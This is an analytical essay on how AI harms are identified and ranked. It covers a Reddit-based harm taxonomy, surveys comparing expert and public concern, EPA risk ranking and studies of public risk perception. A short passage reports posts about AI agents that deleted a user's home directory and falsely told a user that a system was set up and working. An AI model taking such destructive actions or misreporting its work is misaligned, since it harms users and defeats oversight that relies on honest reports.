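An open invitation does not bring in everyone equally. The volunteers came from several countries and included journalists and lawyers as well as computer scientists, but many were professionals of the kind an expert panel might recruit. The authors include university researchers, a member of Volkswagen's machine-learning laboratory and an employee of India's telecommunications department, all taking part in a personal capacity. The queer audit drew on people with lived experience, but they also had backgrounds in AI research or policy. None had professional experience of developing the kinds of system they were auditing, and the group assessing the labelling operation discussed the conditions of workers who were not present.

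Payment affects who can take part. The volunteers were unpaid, and the project took no money from companies or governments, which protected its independence. But Abercrombie and colleagues report that the work took hundreds of hours and may not be sustainable. Someone with two jobs or a sick child is unlikely to attend an unpaid fortnightly meeting. Pranav and colleagues do not mention paying their participants, who had already been able to attend a conference. Payment allowed the scenario and crowdsourcing studies to recruit strangers, although it also attracted people who wanted to finish quickly.

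Participants' control over the result varies just as much. Crowd workers and story writers submit their text, and researchers decide what it means. In the audit, a queer organisation chose the cases, coded the answers and published the findings, so control stayed within the community, if not with every participant. The AIAAIC volunteers could argue over each definition and change it. But no developer had to act on what any of these groups produced, and because the audit used imaginary systems, its participants had no particular company to send their findings to.

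### Reading what people post

People also describe harms without being asked. Reddit, a discussion website, hosts over 100,000 active forums, where users usually write under a pseudonym. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used its posts to build a taxonomy without starting from any expert list. An AI model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, did most of the reading:

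1. The researchers labelled 434 posts by hand and used them to refine the model's instructions for recognising a post about AI harm.
2. They chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of such posts. From these they collected 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026, and the model kept 575,000.
3. For each of these, the model recorded details such as who was harmed and how severe the author seemed to find it, then wrote a short summary.
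4. The model extracted brief concepts from the summaries, such as "API token leaks", and merged similar ones until about 43,000 remained.
5. The researchers gave it the 20,000 most common concepts, which it arranged into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.
6. The model went back to the posts and assigned each one to every category that fitted.

The computing cost about $3,500, so a product team could repeat the exercise often. Posts can reveal a problem within days, whereas the Delphi study took months.

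The fifth step favours common complaints because it discards concepts that too few posts mention, regardless of how severe the harm is. This removes more than half of the merged concepts. The model also set the boundaries between categories, and Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers might have drawn them differently.

### What the filter kept and what it missed

Rowe and colleagues report that the filter in the second step had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. By these figures, 70% of the posts it kept concerned AI harm, and it kept 97% of all the posts about AI harm. The researchers aimed for high recall so as not to lose unusual reports.

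The researchers calculated both from 100 posts, of which the filter had kept 50 and rejected 50. The results imply that 35 of the 50 kept posts were real reports and that one of the 50 rejected posts was a report the filter had missed:

precision = 35 / 50 = 0.70

recall = 35 / (35 + 1) ≈ 0.97

This recall figure does not carry over to the whole collection, where the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it kept. If one in 50 of the 5.1 million rejected posts was also a real report, the filter missed about 102,500 of them. It kept about 402,500 real reports, which is 70% of 575,000. Recall over the whole collection would then be:

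402,500 / (402,500 + 102,500) ≈ 0.80

Because this estimate depends on a single missed post, the true figure could be much higher or lower.

The precision does carry over, within the limits of a small sample, and it implies that some 170,000 of the 575,000 posts are not about AI harm at all. Rowe and colleagues relied on the later sorting to remove such posts, but only about 22,000 ended up under "Other". Many of the rest are probably still in the category counts:

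| Category | Share of the 575,000 posts | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 45% | Minor annoyances |
| Hallucinations and inaccuracies | 16% | Failure to follow instructions |
| Psychological distress | 14% | Anxiety and existential distress about AI |
| Technical failures | 14% | Bugs and crashes |
| Platform governance | 14% | Wrongly blocked content |
| Privacy violations | 13% | Exposure of personal information |
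| Bias and unfairness | 12% | Algorithmic management of gig workers |
| Financial harm | 11% | Job losses |
| Autonomous agents and devices | 9% | Smart device malfunctions |
| Misleading content | 8% | Deepfakes |
| Cybersecurity | 2% | Attacks through malicious instructions |
| Intellectual property | 2% | Imitation of artists' styles |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a post can belong to several categories. They measure what people chose to write about rather than how likely each harm is, since an angry user can post many times and a humiliated teenager may not post at all.

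A single count can also combine people in very different positions. The deepfake subcategory, for example, contains about 15,000 posts. One was from a person whose harassers had used an AI tool to edit old photographs and publish the results in replies to that person's posts. Another was from someone struggling with a pornography addiction, who complained that such a tool had too few safeguards. Both were affected, but a developer would need to protect them in different ways.

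### Comparison with the expert list

Two of the researchers compared the new taxonomy with the 24 subdomains of the MIT Repository to see what Reddit users had left out. They judged 13 to be fully covered, eight partly covered and three not covered: power centralisation, environmental harm, and AI welfare and rights. Some posts mentioned these three subjects, but too few to form separate categories.

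The Reddit taxonomy has gaps where the Delphi panel's concerns were greatest. Of the five risks the panel rated most severe, the taxonomy fully covers only false information. It partly covers dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, and does not cover power centralisation at all. A partial match can be loose, and for competition between developers the closest was a subcategory about exaggerated marketing claims.

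This is hardly surprising, because over 70% of the posts describe harm to the author, and people cannot report being harmed by a catastrophe that has not happened. Rowe and colleagues add that people struggle to connect a society-wide harm to any particular AI product. A developer should not take the absence of Reddit posts about the concentration of power as a sign that the risk is small.

Rowe and colleagues also name several harms that the MIT list lacks, including unfair pay algorithms for gig workers, the use of personal data for training without consent, and extra work for employees when managers adopt AI too early. Some of these are closer to subdivisions of existing entries than to new harms. The researchers themselves match gig work to the MIT entry on inequality and job quality, and training without consent to the one on the devaluation of human effort. The detail is still useful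 because a tester can do more with a complaint about a delivery app's pay calculations than with a broad heading like inequality.

Grief over a discontinued AI companion has no counterpart in that comparison, and Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. About 8,500 posts, or 1.5%, describe this grief. The number of these posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew the older GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Smaller rises followed changes at Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Some people wrote as if they had been bereaved, while one rejected the idea of an "AI friend" but missed the old model's tone.

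The MIT list includes emotional dependence under overreliance, but there the harm is the attachment itself, whereas these users suffered when it was cut off. A company could therefore make one harm worse while trying to reduce the other, for example by abruptly changing a companion that it thinks people depend on too much. A taxonomy with no entry for these users' grief does not prompt the company to consider whether they have a valid objection to the withdrawal. Rowe and colleagues suggest giving users advance notice, a gradual shutdown and a way to keep their conversations.

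The posts also add detail to risks that experts already list. Reports about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, rose steeply in early 2026. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Another user's agent repeatedly told them that a system was connected and working when the agent had never set it up. The second case suggests testing whether an agent's account of its work matches what it did.

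### Whose reports these are

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the researchers did not systematically test how well the model handled languages other than English. About 8,500 posts concern predatory lending apps and automated harassment over debts, so the data include some borrowers, but a woman in Nairobi who discusses her loan refusal with her neighbours in Swahili would not appear. Older people and people without time to write online are also likely to be missing.

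The researchers also have a stake in the subject. Four of the five work at Google, and the fifth, Jacqueline Rowe of the University of Edinburgh, did the research as a student researcher there. Google makes the model that sorted the posts, and the team developed its filter using forums that include ones about Google's own AI products. This does not show that the results are biased, and the team has published its instructions to the model so that others can check them. But the researchers also chose which findings to emphasise. They describe frustration, the largest of the 12 categories, as probably a lower priority for policymakers because ordinary product improvements can deal with many of the complaints. That may be right, but the judgement comes from people connected to a company that sells such products. The researchers acknowledge that labour economists or environmental scientists might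 have highlighted other harms.

The people who wrote the posts had no part in these decisions. Rowe and colleagues accept that posting in public does not mean agreeing to take part in research. They paraphrased the posts they quote, left the originals out of the published dataset and used a service that does not train AI models on the text it processes. These measures protect the posters' privacy but give them no way to object when the model classifies their reports as "minor annoyances".

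## Where expert and public priorities diverge

Long before AI, experts and the public disagreed about which risks to tackle first. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), a task force of about 75 managers and specialists at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked 31 environmental problems by risk, then compared the rankings with opinion polls. The agency's programmes followed the polls more closely than they followed the task force's rankings.

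### The EPA's two lists

The task force considered cancer, other effects on health, ecological damage, and "welfare effects" such as damage to materials. It ranked the problems roughly under each heading and did not try to add the headings together. In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk*, an issue of the agency's magazine from November 1987, task force member Frederick Allen set the results beside polls that the Roper Organization had taken between 1984 and 1986. Roper's list had 15 problems:

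| Problem | EPA staff | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and hazardous waste | Medium to low | High (1st) |
| Chemical plant accidents | Medium to low | High (3rd) |
| Outdoor air pollution | High to medium | High (4th) |
| Pesticides in food | High to medium | Medium (7th) |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low (10th) |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low (11th) |
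| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare | Low (15th) |

The staff ranked waste sites low because they added up harm across the whole country, and relatively few people lived close enough to a site for it to hurt them. In the Roper polls, 76% of the public called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was near enough to their homes to threaten their health. Many who called the problem serious may have been thinking of the people who did live near a dump, or objecting to the dumping itself.

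EPA staff recognized the danger of global warming well before most of the public, who had barely heard of it. But their rankings were not measurements either, because the task force had to fill large gaps in the data with its members' collective judgement, according to *EPA Staff Ranks Environmental Problems According to Danger* (1987), a summary of the findings in the newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News.

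The task force also wrote that the agency's attention to low-risk problems was "not necessarily inappropriate", because that attention might be what kept the risks low. The staff had assessed the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because a programme was working. AI harms can rank low for the same reason. A company whose filter stops nearly all attempts to undress people in photographs will record few such images, but it would be wrong to conclude that it no longer needs the filter.

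The agency was also not free to follow its staff's list. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, attributed part of the mismatch to the dozen or so environmental laws that the EPA enforces, each with its own standards, which left it little room to compare risks across programmes. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, also lists political and public pressure, bureaucratic habit and poor data as causes. Public opinion thus influenced the agency's budget partly through Congress.

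### Jobs, human connection and false information

For AI, a direct comparison comes from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. In the summer and autumn of 2024, the American polling organisation surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts, who were authors of AI research. The table gives the share of each group who were "extremely" or "very" concerned:

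| Concern | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |

Of these four, both groups worried most about inaccurate information. The experts' levels of concern about the other three differed clearly, while the public's were within two points of each other. A developer who ranked harms by the experts' answers would put job losses well below bias, but one who used the public's answers would have no reason to put either first.

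The public was also more pessimistic about AI in general. Among US adults, 51% were more concerned than excited about its growing use, compared with 15% of the experts. Some 43% of the public expected AI to harm them personally more than benefit them, and 24% expected the reverse. Among the experts, 76% expected to benefit personally.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) expected to find a similar divide over risks but mostly did not. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they surveyed 4,260 people in June and July 2024 who had recently posted papers on AI. The AI researchers chose from a list of possible harms taken from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service,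 while the researchers' was reduced social interaction.

That seems to contradict Pew's result on human connection, but the questions differed. Pew asked how worried people were about each harm, while the UCL team asked respondents to tick the harms they thought AI could cause. A researcher can think AI could cause a harm without worrying much about it. The UCL comparison is also loose because it compares researchers in 92 countries with the public in one, the surveys were a year apart, and only about 5% of the researchers invited completed theirs. But O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between their British respondents and the rest. Experts and the public can evidently agree on which harms rank near the top and still differ in how worried they are.

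### Half the weight or a third

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) tried to work out how much perceived risks and benefits each contribute to people's overall view of AI. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, mostly in Germany. Each participant saw 15 of 71 short statements about AI in ten years' time, such as "destroys many jobs" or "improves our health", and rated how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

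On average, the experts found the developments likelier, less risky and more useful:

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The researchers then used regression, a statistical method that here finds the weights that best predict each person's overall rating from their ratings of risk and benefit. On the converted scale, the results were:

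experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

The public's weight on risk is about half its weight on benefit (0.361 / 0.703 ≈ 0.51), while the experts' is about a third (0.195 / 0.623 ≈ 0.31). If two members of the public see the same benefit in AI but one rates it ten points riskier, the equation predicts that person's overall rating will be 3.6 points lower. For two experts, the predicted difference would be about 2 points.

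It would be easy to conclude that the public dislikes AI because it gives more weight to risk. The equations suggest otherwise. Putting the public's average ratings for risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives:

−10.1 − 0.195 × 34.7 + 0.623 × (−5.2) ≈ −20

That is almost exactly the public's overall rating of −19.7, so an expert who saw as much risk and as little benefit as the average German would be about as negative. Almost all of the gap between the two groups comes from how risky and how useful they think AI will be, and very little comes from how they weigh risk against usefulness.

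The weights are uncertain. The researchers didn't ask participants to weigh risk against benefit, so they had to infer the weights from differences between people. The expert figure is based on only 119 respondents, whom the team recruited partly through its own contacts, and 11 of them described their knowledge of AI as basic.

### Training on other people's work

The way researchers recruit people and word questions can explain part of a gap between experts and the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public during 2025. One question was whether companies should be able to train AI on publicly available material, much of it under copyright, without explicit consent. Only 4% of the public said yes, compared with 31% of the practitioners, though most practitioners (64%) were also against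 it.

Neither sample was random. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. Most respondents were European, and 30% of the public sample worked in technology. People who choose to answer a survey about AI they find on Reddit may well have stronger views on it than the general public.

In the UCL survey, 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers said companies should need the creator's explicit permission, compared with 37% of the public in a 2023 British poll. However, 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Without those answers, the shares are 49% of the public (37 / 75), 49% of university researchers (47 / 95) and about 45% of industry researchers (43 / 95), so the gap nearly disappears.

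The UCL survey included a middle option that Loakman and Lin's lacked, under which companies may use the material unless its creator opts out. Some practitioners who would accept an opt-out may therefore have said yes in Loakman and Lin's survey. A policymaker could cite one survey to show that AI researchers share the public's view of consent and the other to show that they do not, and should probably cite both.

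### Which experts

The gap also depends on who counts as an expert. The people in Pew's sample build or study AI, but many of them may not specialize in its harms. Only a quarter were highly concerned about job losses. The Delphi panel of AI risk specialists, by contrast, counted inequality and unemployment, along with environmental harm, among the risks most likely to end in catastrophe even with precautions.

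Few of the UCL researchers named environmental harm when asked what one thing most worried them about AI. Damage to the environment was mentioned by 1.3%, and AI's use of energy and water by 1.4%. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or do irreversible damage on a similar scale.

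Karanam, who did most of the sorting of these answers for the UCL team, calls the 3% a corrective to media hype about extinction. The figure does show that extinction is not most researchers' leading worry, but a researcher who puts its chance at 5% might still name misinformation because it is already happening. The categories also split related worries. Another 4% named alignment and control, the problem of making AI systems act on human values and keeping them under human control. Together, the extinction and alignment categories are about as large as the one for jobs.

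None of these surveys included the same question for both AI researchers and risk specialists, so they cannot show exactly how far apart the two groups are. The Delphi panel estimated probabilities of catastrophe, Pew's experts reported how concerned they felt, and the UCL researchers named a single worry. Still, on unemployment the risk specialists seem closer to the public than to the AI researchers. A regulator who writes that experts are relaxed about job losses needs to specify whether that means AI researchers or risk specialists.

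Experts' views also vary with where they work. In Pew's survey, 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. In the UCL survey, researchers who worked for companies were more likely than those at universities to say that the public worries too much. An expert panel drawn mainly from industry would therefore probably appear to differ more from the public than one drawn from universities, and the panel's balance of men and women would also affect the gap.

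### The public in late 2026

The Pew and UCL surveys date from 2024, and the public's worries seem to have widened since. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2023 American survey in which most people gave existential risk little prominence and worried more about concrete problems such as losing their jobs. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

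A question that mentions human survival invites concern, and people can be "somewhat concerned" about many things, so a forced choice in the same poll is more useful for setting priorities. When asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. Loss of control is therefore a serious worry for the public but not the leading one. The UCL researchers, too, named malicious use most often.

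In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Around half gave that much importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, raised both of the leading concerns. He told the reporters that his main worry was job losses, including his own, and also brought up the killer robots in the film *Terminator*.

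These results suggest that the public, like specialists, thinks about catastrophe and not only everyday harms. They do not show whether the gap between the public and experts has grown or shrunk, because neither poll surveyed experts, whose opinions may also have changed. Fortune notes that even the leaders of companies building the most advanced systems have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

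### What the disagreements are about

Two groups can rank a harm differently because they disagree about how likely it is, how bad it would be, what benefits AI brings in return, or whether to trust the people in charge. A single question about "concern" mixes all four. The ratings that Brauner and colleagues collected for each statement allow a partial separation. In each cell, the experts' average comes first and the public's second:

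| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood | Personal risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −33 / −24 | −51 / −46 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 / 26 | 18 / 40 | −40 / −30 | −48 / −44 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 / 13 | 62 / 38 | −48 / −21 | −59 / −33 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 13 / −14 | 3 / −34 |
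| decides on medical treatments | 47 / 30 | 13 / 46 | 55 / 6 | 39 / −15 |

Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so small differences mean nothing, but several of these are large.

The public and the experts disagree about loss of control and loneliness mainly over how likely they are. Both groups thought these outcomes bad to a similar degree, but only the public expected them. The experts were more worried than the public that AI would favour certain groups of people, which they were far more confident would happen and rated as worse. Some of the difference in likelihood ratings may come from the examples each group has heard most about. Someone who has watched a friend withdraw into conversations with a companion chatbot will find the loneliness prediction easier to believe than an academic who has only read about such cases.

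Differing views of AI's abilities probably explain some of these disputes. In the Pew Research Center survey, 51% of the experts thought AI would be better than human drivers at driving people around, compared with 19% of the public. Someone who rates AI's abilities highly has reason to expect both larger benefits and more dangerous capabilities, so a high opinion of its abilities doesn't indicate less concern overall.

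Job losses are different because the two groups gave similar ratings for likelihood and personal risk but disagreed about whether losing many jobs would be bad. The public gave it an overall value of −34, while the experts' average was slightly positive. A forecast of how many jobs will be lost would not settle this disagreement. The survey did not ask for reasons, but some experts may have been thinking of people freed from dull work, and some members of the public of people unable to pay their mortgages.

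That is a disagreement about severity, which these surveys measure worst. None of them used a scale of deaths, money or rights like the Delphi panel's. The closest measure is the overall rating of how positive or negative a development would be if it came true. The public's average rating for "destroys humanity" was −43, almost the same as for "leads to personal loneliness", but hardly anyone can have meant that the two are equally bad. The typical participant spent about ten minutes on the whole survey. People answering that quickly may have been registering dislike without considering how much worse one thing was than another, so a developer should not turn their answers into severity weights.

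People can also be right about the facts and still disagree about how severe a problem is, because they count harm to different people. EPA staff assessing waste sites counted total harm across the country, while a family beside a leaking dump would reasonably look at the harm to itself.

Experts and the public disagree most, and most consistently, about benefits. In the UCL comparison, fewer than 1% of researchers said they did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. The experts in Brauner's survey thought AI that decides on medical treatments would be very useful, while the public saw almost no benefit and much more risk. However, O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw high risks as well as high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

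The formula that multiplies likelihood by severity leaves out benefits, but they can still affect people's answers. Someone who expects nothing good from a product may report high concern about every harm it could cause. A developer who reads that concern as a high estimate of likelihood may work on making an already rare failure rarer, when the person's objection was that the product was not worth any risk. Asking about benefits separately would avoid this mistake.

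Experts and the public are least clearly divided on trust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Pew's survey, 55% of experts and 59% of the public lacked confidence that companies would act responsibly, and 53% of experts and 62% of the public lacked confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. The gap between university and industry experts was much wider than either of these.

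Trust also affects estimates of likelihood. The Delphi panel thought a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities much less likely if governments and companies took precautions. Two people could both accept that and still disagree about the danger, because only one of them expects the precautions to be taken. Evidence that companies keep their safety promises might reduce that disagreement, but more technical evidence about what AI can do would not. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

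## How public judgements go wrong, and when they only look wrong

People tend to estimate how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability effect. This often works because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones, but a vivid film or a recent disaster also makes examples easy to recall. In the 1970s, researchers in Oregon measured the resulting errors by asking people about causes of death, for which good statistics exist.

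### Forty-one causes of death

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe the experiments. The participants were college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. In one experiment they learned that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year, then estimated the annual deaths from 40 other causes. The last column of the table comes from a follow-up study, which counted the deaths that an Oregon newspaper reported in alternate months over a year:

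| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Participants' estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 183 | 0 |
| Tornadoes | 99 | 564 | 36 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,476 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 7,109 | 12 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 88,879 | 715 |
| All diseases | 1,740,450 | 88,838 | 111 |

Participants overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. For setting priorities, errors in the order matter more than errors in the numbers. Participants' estimates were about a third of the true figure for homicide but about a thirtieth for stroke. They therefore thought the two killed similar numbers of people, when stroke killed 11 times as many.

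Their estimates closely followed newspaper coverage. Across all the causes, the correlation between estimated deaths and deaths reported in the newspaper was about 0.70. After the researchers allowed for how common each cause really was, it rose to 0.89 for the Oregon paper and 0.85 for one in Massachusetts. This doesn't prove that newspapers caused the errors, since editors may print what already interests their readers.

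The wording of a question can distort answers just as badly. When researchers asked how many of every 100,000 people with influenza die, the average answer was 393. When they told people that 80 million catch it each year and asked how many die, the average was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. A developer who wants likelihood estimates from the public should therefore ask in more than one way.

When a harm is frightening enough, people may ignore its likelihood altogether. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, asked how much people would pay to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The amount did not change when the risk was ten times as large. Under the formula that multiplies likelihood by severity, the priority should have risen tenfold.

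### How a fear spreads

Most people learn about dangers from others. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares this to a signal passing through a series of amplifiers. Scientists, journalists, campaigners, public agencies and friends each select part of the information they receive about a danger, add an interpretation and pass it on. The signal can grow stronger or weaker at every step.

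Public concern about nuclear power grew much stronger after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Kasperson and colleagues thought the radiation would probably kill no one, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. By contrast, the public showed little interest in the well-documented hazards of smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon gas in homes.

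Distorted public judgements can start with experts. In 1984, amid public alarm about contaminated food and water, the EPA assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide. It focused on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that fumes from leaded petrol were another significant source. The public therefore heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from the air.

Kasperson and colleagues conclude that there is no such thing as a "true" risk as opposed to a "distorted" one, which seems too strong. Public reactions cause real harm, which an assessment should count, but the number of people who died of strokes did not depend on newspaper coverage.

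In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain how a fear can keep growing without new evidence. In an availability cascade, the more often people hear a belief, the more plausible it seems, and the more of them repeat it. Some repeat it because they know little about the subject and assume that others know more. Others have doubts but repeat it to avoid disapproval. Campaigners who understand this can try to set off a cascade.

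Their main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, which helps explain why hazardous waste topped the public's list of environmental problems in the 1980s. Between 1942 and 1953, a chemical company put more than 21,000 tons of waste into an abandoned canal. It then covered the canal and sold it to the local school board for a dollar. A school and about 200 houses were built there. After the canal overflowed in 1976, officials found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The EPA did not consider these levels threatening, but newspapers reported the residents' fears, and a local woman, Lois Gibbs, went door to door organising protests. In 1978 the state declared a health emergency and agreed to move 239 families.

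Two years later, a study reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it to the press before peer review, and it later proved flawed. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which set aside $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites. Anyone who questioned the danger risked being accused of joining a cover-up. According to Kuran and Sunstein, follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among residents, and nobody has proved that the site ever posed a significant risk.

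Wilson and Fuchs (2009), in *Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation*, reply that such campaigns do more good than harm. They argue that judging by past incidents is sensible when there is no better information, and that without public pressure Congress can wait endlessly for scientific certainty. They consider Superfund worthwhile whatever the danger at Love Canal, because other sites were hazardous, and they cite a study of 148 sites in which 81% had maximum cancer risks above the EPA's acceptable level.

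Both sides could be right about Love Canal, since a campaign can exaggerate a danger and still produce a useful law. But the law's benefits do not show that waste deserved the money more than other risks such as smoking, which Kuran and Sunstein note killed about 400,000 Americans a year. One case also cannot show how often cascades mislead people. Kuran and Sunstein admit in a footnote that they are exploiting the availability effect by telling such a memorable story.

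A developer who suddenly receives many reports of one AI harm has a similar problem. The harm may have become more common, or people may only be talking about it more. Counting separate cases, rather than posts or articles, would help the developer tell which.

### Do catastrophe headlines crowd out present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain during 2024. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Everyone then rated each kind of outcome. The first experiment asked how far AI could cause it, the second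 asked how likely it was and how large its impact would be, and the third asked all three questions.

The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 rise could be due to chance. The only sign that the headlines drew concern away from present harms came in the second study, where people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third study did not reproduce it.

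These results are good evidence that a few headlines do not make people indifferent to bias or deepfakes. But a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose between harms, whereas a participant can rate them all highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the effect on institutions, funding and regulators as an open question. Even if present harms did lose funding, talk of extinction might not be the reason. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that such talk drives hype and investment. It suggests that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction.

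### Failures people see and failures they miss

People can also overlook a danger because nothing they see suggests it. In the Carnegie Mellon University study *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. The scenarios covered 12 "failure modes", or recurring ways generative AI goes wrong. About half the participants read only what the user wanted, such as nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and named something that could go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong, such as Waso suggesting a recipe containing nuts. Both groups then described a possible consequence.

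When participants had to predict the failure themselves, they mentioned poor output in 27.8% of their answers and invented facts in 26.7%. They rarely mentioned failures that begin with the developer, such as collecting people's data without consent or not explaining what a system cannot do.

People were better at naming the harm when they could see the failure. In one scenario, a bored user asks for fun places to visit nearby, and Waso replies with a real person's name, address, email and phone number. Of the roughly 20 people who read only the request, eight mentioned wasted time, four mentioned physical injury, and few if any mentioned exposed personal details. Ten of the roughly 20 who also read the reply mentioned exposed personal details.

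Li and colleagues describe participants as often unaware of the developers' failures, but the evidence is limited. The survey asked for one thing that could go wrong, so someone who knew of several would probably give the most familiar. Most scenarios also cast the participant as a user, and 93% of the sample used such tools, which would draw attention to the chatbot's answers. People who did not use AI mentioned data collection more often, and one called the technology "built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". People can also learn about problems they can't see in a chatbot's answers. Environmental damage is one such problem, and 11.6% of participants mentioned it when explaining their opinion of AI's impact, perhaps because the press has covered it.

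An affected person can therefore be a reliable source on a harm but not on its cause. The girl in the faked photograph knows what the picture did to her, but not whether the image generator's filter failed or the developer never built one. The developer should ask her how bad the harm was and look for the cause in its own records. Some affected people can also help identify causes, as participants in the queer community audit did, but those participants knew more about AI than most people do.

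### What affected people can get wrong

People cannot always detect the harms done to them. If a lender's algorithm turns down a woman in Nairobi because of where she lives, she sees only a refusal and may blame her income. She would have to compare many applications to see the pattern, and she has no means of doing that. A lack of complaints would therefore be weak evidence that the algorithm was fair.

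Adding an "anything else?" box to a survey will probably not reveal such harms. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked at a diagram of reasons a car might not start and estimated how often each was the cause. Those who saw the full diagram attributed 46.8% of failures to the starter, the ignition, mischief and "all other problems" combined. A second group saw a diagram without the first three, so its figure for "all other problems" should have been about 46.8%, but it was 14.0%. People who rate a list of AI harms may similarly underweight harms that the list omits.

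Experience can also make people complacent. Slovic and colleagues cite research from 1962 showing that people living on flood plains tended to treat the worst recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about. They also report that most people think they are less likely than average to be harmed by the products they use. A bad driver may complete hundreds of trips without an accident and conclude that he drives well. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year without trouble could make the same mistake.

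Some people get used to bad treatment. A delivery driver who has only ever worked for apps may come to see unexplained pay cuts as part of the job and rate them as minor. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. A survey cannot easily detect it, because a low rating may also mean that the driver really does not mind. It would help to ask drivers who have worked both with and without such pay cuts. Without a check like this, researchers could dismiss anyone less upset than they expected by saying that the person had got used to it.

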